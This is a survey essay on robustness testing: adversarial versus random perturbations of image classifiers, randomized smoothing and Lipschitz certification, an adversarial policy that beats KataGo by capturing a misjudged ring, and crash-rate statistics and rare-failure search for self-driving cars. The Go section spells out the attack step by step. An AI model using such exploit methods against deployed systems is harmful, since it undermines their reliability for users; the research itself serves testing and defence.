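Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, asks whether a successful attack indicates a risk from random disturbances of the same size. The paper first compares attacks on ResNet-50 with brute-force sampling of up to 700,000 random perturbations per image, counting an image as failing if any of them changed the answer. Attacks fooled the network on far more images than random sampling did, and the two became comparable only when the permitted change was large. By the rule of three, an image that survives all 700,000 perturbations has a failure probability below about 4 in a million for that kind of noise.

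To study perturbations between random noise and an attack, Rossolini takes the direction v of a successful attack, draws a normal vector with mean κv, and rescales it to the length of the attack. At κ = 0 this is isotropic noise. As κ grows, the draws concentrate around v and eventually reproduce the attack. The cosine of the angle between a draw and v is about κ/√(d + κ²). Rossolini's reference value for κ is the fourth root of d, which is about 20 for ImageNet. The typical angle there is still 87 degrees, so the draws remain close to ordinary noise.

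The table gives results for ResNet-50 with perturbations of length 2.0. Rossolini ran each attack on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and estimated the share of failures from 256 draws per photograph. FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD all take gradient steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. FGSM takes one step, MI-FGSM takes ten with momentum, and PGD takes twenty. DN, Rossolini's own attack, averages gradients over noisy copies to find directions whose neighbours also fail.

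| Attack | Photographs fooled | Draws that fail at κ ≈ 20 | κ at which a quarter of draws fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 97.3% | 26.6% | 19 |
| FGSM | 88.3% | 20.0% | 25 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.7% | 19.7% | 24 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 6.9% | 56 |

PGD is the strongest attack by success rate but the least informative about noise, because it can find failures that noise would almost never reach. With a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value instead of a limit on length, it again caused every photograph to be misclassified, but only 3.1% of draws failed at the reference value of κ, and κ had to reach 165 before a quarter did. FGSM, which most researchers regard as weak, finds failures that near-random draws reach more often.

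A low failure share at small κ does not by itself indicate a narrow, unrepresentative failure region, although Rossolini interprets it that way. Suppose the boundary is flat, perpendicular to v, and one tenth of the attack's length away, so that the failure region is a half-space. In 150,528 dimensions, practically no draws cross the boundary at κ = 30 and practically all do at κ = 50. A half-space can therefore produce as low a failure share at small κ as a narrow region. The measure also depends on the attack. The network is the same in every row of the table, but the value in the last column ranges from 19 to 56.

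Limits on how much each pixel value can change further complicate the comparison. The largest of 150,528 normally distributed numbers is about 4.5 times the typical size, so noise rescaled until its largest entry is 8/255 has less than a quarter of the length of an attack that changes every value by 8/255. This shorter length puts random noise at a disadvantage regardless of its direction.

Rossolini found that the network already had low confidence on most of the photographs at high risk from nearly random draws. Confidence may therefore help identify inputs that ordinary noise could cause the network to misclassify, though it is a poor guide against an attacker.

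### Do attacks say anything about accidents?

Researchers disagree about how to use such results when nobody is attacking the system. Critics of adversarial testing, whose objections Rossolini reviews, argue that it measures security against an attacker who searches for the worst input. Rain, dust and sensor noise involve no such search, so these critics consider computed perturbations unrealistic and largely uninformative about the accidents that safety engineers care about. They regard the 700,000 harmless draws as better evidence.

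In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a system on known cases gives no information about disturbances outside those cases, while finding the smallest change that breaks the system at least shows how much room for error it has. They use the word "attack" only for brevity and stress that their analysis doesn't assume anyone intends the change.

If the boundary is flat, the error rate under random noise can be calculated from the distance to the nearest failure, and vice versa. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the nearest failure is at distance r, noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate causes an error with probability 1 − Φ(r/σ). If a search finds the nearest failure at distance 0.1, the implied error rate is 2.3% when σ is 0.05 and about 3 in 10 million when σ is 0.02. Measuring the second rate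 without the search would take millions of random tests. But the calculation assumes a flat boundary, and the ImageNet counts above show that it can be badly wrong.

A bigger difficulty is that accidental perturbations are seldom isotropic. Sutton and colleagues point out that natural changes to a scene can stop an adversarial image from working, while random noise added to the same image almost never does, so the two must affect classifiers differently. Fawzi and colleagues made a network classify an image as a pineapple by adding a perturbation built entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". They had to search for the right combination of words, but a perturbation with a regular structure can evidently do harm at a size where noise does not.

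The critics are right that an attack's success rate doesn't measure how often a classifier will fail by accident. Surviving isotropic noise is also weak evidence of safety, because it mostly reflects the number of input dimensions. Under either view, the sensible next step after finding a nearby failure is to test the kinds of disturbance that will occur in use, starting with the images closest to a failure.

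### A worst-case guarantee from random samples

Random noise does give a guarantee against every small change in one construction, which turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. Given an image, g returns the class that f is most likely to output after normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight form of the guarantee, improving on two earlier, looser versions.

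If f returns the leading class with probability at least p, above one half, then no change to the image shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. R is called the certified radius.

The proof works by finding the most fragile f consistent with p. A change δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that assign the leading class to a share p of the original cloud, the one whose share falls most after the shift is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. The same argument identifies the most powerful statistical test between two distributions. After the shift, the half-space's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other f consistent with p keeps at least this share. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone,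 because the half-space fails just beyond R.

The tester has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f gives the same class to 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. Then p is at least 0.989, with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is about 1.14. The noise has a length of about 194, some 170 times the radius. As in the √d law, the random changes must be far longer than the chosen perturbations covered by the guarantee.

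Sutton and colleagues object that methods of this kind need exponentially many samples, because finding one noisy copy that f misclassifies takes that many. This is true when noise is used to search for adversarial examples, but smoothing requires only that errors under noise be uncommon, which a few thousand samples can establish. It gets its guarantee by replacing f with a smoothed classifier.

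The main restriction is that the certificate applies to g, so someone who deploys f on its own gets no protection from it. Training f on noisy images does not replace the vote. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy considerably and left single predictions about as easy to attack as before. Smoothing still needs an f that works on very noisy images, and a classifier trained only on clean photographs usually does not. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, but Salman and colleagues showed in 2020 that placing a denoiser in front of an existing classifier also works. The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so Brau and colleagues warn that a confidently wrong classifier remains confidently wrong throughout the radius.

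### What smoothing costs in high dimension

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 500 test photographs using 100,000 noisy copies of each, which took 110 seconds per photograph. They chose σ separately for each radius.

| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct, ignoring the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise. Testing more copies increases the radius very little. If all n copies get the same answer, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 1 − 6.9/n, which is the rule of three at a stricter confidence level. For n = 100,000, this limits the radius to 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would require 24 million copies that all get the same answer, and 6σ would require 7 billion.

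The formula for R does not contain d, but a change of fixed length alters each pixel value less when it is spread across a larger image. A change of length 1 can turn one pixel value from black to white or alter 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255. Altering every value in the image by 8 levels takes a length of about 12. Certifying robustness to a change of that length with 100,000 copies would require σ above 3, on a scale where white is 1, and that much noise would leave nothing recognisable in the image. Blum and colleagues, in a 2020 paper that Rossolini cites, warn that smoothing might be unable to certify robustness to changes that are limited for each pixel value in high-dimensional images.

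Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image and divides the noise's standard deviation, σ, by four. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the σ, which makes the guaranteed radius four times as large. However, a change that looks the same also has four times the ℓ2 norm on the larger image, so higher resolution neither weakens nor strengthens the guarantee.

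### Certification in 2025 and 2026

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification, because it works on large networks of any design. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that this is possible because the certificate depends only on the class probabilities under noise, so the network can remain a black box. Certifying each input requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies, much as it did in 2019. The basic method is for classification, so it does not directly cover systems that write free text.

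Two other approaches avoid sampling. Formal verification encodes the network as a system of constraints and uses a solver to check whether any permitted change to the input alters the answer. Brau and colleagues note that solving this exactly is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, which rules it out for networks of practical size, so current tools solve an easier problem and sometimes return "unknown". The other approach builds the network from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. The gap between its two highest scores, divided by √2, is then a certified radius that holds with certainty and takes only one run of the network to compute.

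Networks of this kind used to be small and inaccurate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained them with one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet at radius 1, the larger network is correct and certified on 22.4% of photographs, up from 14.2% for an earlier design, and correct on 41.0% when no certificate is required. At radius 0.14, the figures are 41.2% and 57.0%. The gains had not levelled off as the networks grew. Still, 22.4% is well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached at radius 1 with smoothing in 2019, although each of their certificates had a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

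The approach has not yet carried over to transformers, the design behind most language models and many recent vision models. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so there is no fixed limit on how much they can stretch the distance between two inputs. Researchers have built substitutes that have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing remains the practical option for a large transformer that classifies images. Its guarantee covers changes of less than one brightness level when spread over the whole picture.

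## Go programs that lost to a strategy ordinary play had not revealed

An attack on an image classifier changes pixels in ways that a camera seldom would. In the board game Go, an attacker can only make legal moves, but those moves help decide which positions the other player faces. A Go program's failure probability therefore depends on its opponent. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) described an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games but lost to a novice.

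### How KataGo learned, and how people measured its strength

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, completing 56.6 million games by mid-2022. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches ahead through promising sequences and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the moves rated highest by the search, and its estimated chances of winning closer to the actual results.

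Developers measure a Go program's strength by playing it against other programs and converting the results into Elo ratings. An early KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Wang and colleagues use chains of such results to estimate that KataGo's mid-2022 network plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits it plays better than any human. Its estimated rating with 512 visits is about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player's.

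Players in self-play and rating games choose their moves partly at random, so these games randomly sample the positions that arise when both sides play ordinary, sensible Go.

### Training an opponent against one victim

Wang and colleagues allowed their attacker to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to read the network's weights or compute gradients through it. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

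The attacker was the same type of program as KataGo, but its network was much smaller and started from random weights. It trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the move. A new player learns little from losing every game, so the first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo. Once the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to the full network with increasing amounts of search.

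The first attacker this process produced exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while it was losing under the scoring rules it was set to use. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program. This attacker, which itself used 600 visits per move, had the following results:

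| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win the game, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

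The attacker needed about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but it plays Go poorly. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. After more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, it was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, on which someone rated 1,000 points below an opponent should win about one game in 300. A 17-kyu player is much further below KataGo than that, so ratings would not have predicted the attacker's wins against it.

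### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings beside a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

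The second attacker wins like this:

1. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker gradually places its own stones around the outside of the ring, while KataGo often plays elsewhere.
4. The ring is now trapped between enemy stones inside and outside. KataGo could still save it, often by capturing the small group in the middle, but makes some other move.
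5. The attacker fills the ring's last liberty and removes it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the attacker started the inner group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

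David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same liberties more than once. To evaluate a group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can travel all the way round, and the network may have no way to detect that it has come back to stones already counted. The network would then evaluate a ring with three liberties as if it had many more. Wang and colleagues found that changing the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but hardly affected the state of the game, drastically changed the evaluations of many KataGo networks. This links the error to the closed ring but doesn't establish that double counting causes it.

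### A person repeats it without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine is a strong amateur, about sixth dan according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

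Pelrine then beat both KataGo and a separately developed program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained attacker did worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, though a 17-kyu player would normally win none.

### Why more self-play would have been a poor test

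Wang and colleagues describe these rings as possible but very uncommon in normal play. Nobody has measured their probability, but a made-up example shows how small it could be. Suppose the plan needs 20 moves that KataGo would each choose one time in ten. A self-play game would follow the plan with probability 10⁻²⁰, and the chance of it appearing anywhere in 56.6 million games would be about one in two trillion. The true probability of a ring is surely higher because rings also arise in other ways, but the attacker produces one in nearly every game.

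Self-play can also hide the error when a ring does appear. Both sides use the same network, so the player who could capture the ring is likely to rate it as safe too and leave it alone. Every self-play game has a loser, so a loss doesn't indicate an error. The tester would need some other signal, such as a sudden large drop in the estimated chance of winning.

Simple scripted opponents, including one that played random legal moves, didn't reveal the weakness either. Wang and colleagues found that none did well once KataGo used even four visits. The weakness stayed hidden because of the kinds of opponents KataGo faced, not because it had played too few games. They report that enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

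A very small change to the training distribution made KataGo much better at defending against the attack. In December 2022, Wu changed the training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with rings, which Wu had picked by hand from the attacker's games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 400 games against the new network with search.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

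Wang and colleagues then continued training their attacker against the May 2023 network, and the attacker soon won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others.

For one of these, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it learned a rule that fails on large rings. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

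The table shows the results of attackers trained against each version. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of its victim's.

| Victim | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring positions added | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
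| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues put the first attacker's share at 14%, but Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training cost more than they had assumed. The last figure is so high because the transformer program had a short training run.)

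All the attackers in the table still win by capturing rings, though the rings differ in size, position and contents in ways a human player would find unimportant. Each defence worked against attacks already used against the program. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier attackers, but it was still vulnerable to new variations. Over those rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo.

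The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. A new attacker beat it in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo apparently relied on capturing one stone back, but the rule against repeating a position forbade that. The attack was much less effective at higher visit counts, and it never won against the original 2022 network.

The transformer results make it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents as strong as itself may have little reason to explore such positions. They also found that the transformer program became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it trained, even though it got stronger at normal Go, so ordinary strength is a poor guide to this weakness.

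An unsuccessful attack was weak evidence of safety. The attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games against the nine-round KataGo at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against the same program from an early starting point, with less training and a different history. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but its progress stalled and it won only 4% at 4,096. Judged by this second attacker alone, the program would have seemed nearly secure with enough search.

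### Work since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack's probability of success was 24% against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. This improvement was measured on known positions, and the nine-round experiment shows why it may not carry over to an attacker trained against the new network.

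KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often. They would still need to be tested against attackers trained against them before anyone could call the problem solved.

Wang and colleagues had hoped that training against a varied population of opponents would produce more robust programs than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested *league training*, which uses such a population, among other methods in another two-player game, and a newly trained opponent still beat the resulting players about 94% of the time. Another approach is to make attacks easier to generate and more varied. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations an agent handles badly, without training an opponent.

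### Do positions matter if no sensible opponent creates them?

One could object that KataGo's losses are a curiosity, and that its record against normal players is the fair measure of its ability. The attacker plays terrible Go, and its opening moves would lose to any competent person. It also practised against a copy of KataGo for a million games, and any imperfect program must lose to some opponent.

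The objection is right about uses where no one is trying to create rings, because their low probability then matters. People mostly use KataGo to analyse their own games, where rings are rare, and the attacker's 97% win rate does not measure how often that analysis is wrong.

It is much weaker when the opponent wants to win. A strategy that beats the world's strongest program is sensible to play against that program, even if the same strategy would do badly against a person. The attacker did not succeed simply by becoming a better player, since it loses to novices. Pelrine's wins show that once someone has found the strategy, a person can use it without a copy of the program or a million practice games.

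Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that does not demand perfection. A program fails it if an ordinary skilled person, taking over at well-chosen moments without hindsight, could consistently turn its losses into wins. KataGo fails even with an amateur taking over, because an amateur could defend against these attacks practically every time by capturing the stones inside the ring.

The defences have made the attacks harder, so the objection has somewhat more force for newer versions. Pelrine could not reproduce the two-stone trick at 256 visits or more, and needed over 20 attempts to win with one of the newer ring attacks at 512 visits. But another, which makes the ring bigger, let Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third try.

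## Self-driving cars: counting miles and searching for crashes

Hardly anyone tries to make a self-driving car crash, whereas a Go player who wants to beat KataGo can steer it into positions that ordinary games almost never reach. The public therefore mostly needs to know how often the car crashes in ordinary traffic. Random sampling suits this question because every mile a car drives in service is a draw from its deployment distribution. But fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous number of miles.

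### How many miles without a death?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a self-driving car has the same chance of a fatal failure in each mile, independently of the other miles. By the exact version of the rule of three, the distance it must drive without a death, for 95% confidence, is

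n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet that has driven about 275 million miles without a death can claim that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed when some failures occur. The column headings give the human rates per 100 million miles.

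| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

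At the mileages in the last row, the fleet has an 80% chance of proving its advantage. A 50% chance of proving it for deaths would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish a low death rate before release, though it might establish a low crash rate within a few years.

They also warned that the human benchmark changes over time. It had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and they expected that better cars might lower it further, but it rose. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, and at 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, the requirement drops to about 224 million failure-free miles.

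### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs a taxi service, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, the project had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, and developers almost always kept a trained operator behind the wheel in such tests.

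The new total is close to 275 million miles, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, excluding any whose severity it could not yet confirm from a police report. The 95% upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is 1.10 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

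The evidence is much stronger for less severe outcomes. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same five metropolitan areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below follow from its published rates and differences.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
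| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain these gaps. Even in the first row, the upper end of the 95% interval around three observed crashes is 8.8, less than a sixth of the human figure. The benchmark in the last row includes a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

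In the newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites, its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, used the same approach on 56.7 million miles in 2025. They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That paper compares the mix of crash types for all American operators of driverless cars, most of which publish no mileage. Its results are consistent with this, but a mix of crash types cannot show whether the total number of crashes per mile is high or low.

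Researchers outside Waymo have also checked its record. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers often report nothing. To account for this difference, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study submitted to a journal, read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

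Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of these crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is a 68% reduction, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% from chance variation in the 64 crashes. The judgements were subjective, but the difference would disappear only if the researchers had mistakenly dismissed about 140 reportable Waymo crashes.

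The benefit varied widely by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This helps explain why rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data.

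Insurance claims data don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

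These results are strong evidence that Waymo's service has caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have on the same streets. They provide no evidence about rival companies that do not publish their mileage.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

Developers can collect this kind of evidence only after release, when the public is already exposed to the risk, so they need other methods beforehand. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method tests how well the software handles situations in which people died, but it doesn't measure a crash rate and is unlikely to reveal crashes that only software would cause.

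In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed a directed method that does estimate the probability of failure. They trained two kinds of simulated agent at DeepMind. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other tried to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell.

A typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 attempts. Training had taken almost 300,000 attempts. A random test of that length would have produced about three falls on average, far too few to teach a network which starting poses are dangerous, and would have had about a 6.5% chance of producing none.

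Uesato and colleagues found more failures by using falls already recorded during training, when earlier versions of the agent fell much more often. They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. The predicted probabilities could be wrong for the final agent as long as the network ranked the starting conditions well, and that ranking would carry over if strong and weak versions had trouble with the same ones.

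To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions from the original distribution, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. Random testing could have drawn any of these conditions. Across five agents of each kind, the search reduced the testing needed by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a humanoid fall, while the search took 6 minutes, after 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

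A simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, was also often faster than random testing. But it found no failures for one of the five humanoids, because the agent had learned to handle those starting poses while still falling from others.

Estimating the probability of failure takes an extra step, a form of importance sampling. If f(x) is the predicted risk of a starting condition x, the tester draws x from the original distribution and runs the agent on it with probability √f(x). Each failure then counts as 1/√f(x) failures. The estimate is the sum of these counts divided by the number of runs, multiplied by the average of √f over the original distribution. The second average takes little compute because it needs the predictor but no runs of the agent.

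The square root minimises the variance of the estimate when the same start leads to failure on some runs but not others. A start with a 1% risk gets a tenth as many runs, relative to its natural frequency, as one that always fails. Running it only a hundredth as often would take fewer tests, but its rare failures would carry such large weights that the estimate would be less reliable. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is bad, provided it never assigns zero risk to a start that can fail.

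The aim was to estimate the probability of failure to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts. For driving, this took 750 runs instead of 11,000, or 14 times fewer. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 instead of 510,000, or 34 times fewer. These reductions are much smaller than those for search, which needs to find only one failure, because an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

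Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training. After 500,000 random attempts, 36 of the agents had never failed, so random testing could not distinguish between them. The agent chosen using the directed estimate was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected on average.

### Traffic that turns dangerous at chosen moments

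Uesato and colleagues controlled only how each run began. On a real road, danger usually develops during the drive, as other vehicles brake or change lanes. In the 2023 *Nature* paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to create that danger.

In their simulator, each surrounding vehicle takes one of 33 actions every tenth of a second. It can change lanes to the left or right, or apply one of 31 levels of braking or acceleration. The probability of each action comes from recordings of real traffic. A neural network then determines when to raise the probability of a dangerous action, such as cutting in front of the tested car.

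Each drive's weight is the product, over all steps, of the action's natural probability divided by its probability in the test. A 400-metre drive at highway speed takes more than 100 steps, so changing the behaviour of every vehicle at every step would multiply hundreds of ratios, and a few drives with huge weights would dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues avoid this by changing only the most critical vehicle, and only at critical moments. Otherwise the traffic behaves naturally and the ratio is 1.

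Training the network is hard because almost all driving is uneventful. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a network according to how each drive ends, and when nothing dangerous happens, the adjustment is mostly noise. "Dense" reinforcement learning calculates at each moment whether a crash could follow within about a second. It deletes the moments when no crash could follow and joins the rest, so that the outcome of a drive affects only the decisions that might have mattered.

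In one trial, the network's task was to cause as many crashes as possible. The method deleted 80.5% of whole drives and 99.3% of all time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all the data made no progress. The deletions apply only to training, so the car still drives the full distance during a test.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

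| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

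On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. The crashes had unequal weights, so the estimate needed about 290 of them, compared with 30 in natural traffic.

Feng and colleagues checked this result against 234 million simulated drives in natural traffic. At the crash rate they report, those drives contained about 37 crashes. That many crashes can confirm the overall rate to within about 27%, but they are weak evidence that the method gets each type of crash right.

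The track tests used a real car and simulated traffic, with software keeping the two synchronised. Their speed-ups are the most impressive but have the least support, because the estimate is based on 156 tests and checking it would take 25 million, too many to run on a track.

### Failures that the predictor misses

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester usually makes only one estimate. Suppose there are two kinds of dangerous start. Each makes up one start in 10,000 and always leads to failure, so the true failure probability is 2 in 10,000. The predictor assigns a risk of 1 to the first kind and one in a million to every other start, including the second kind.

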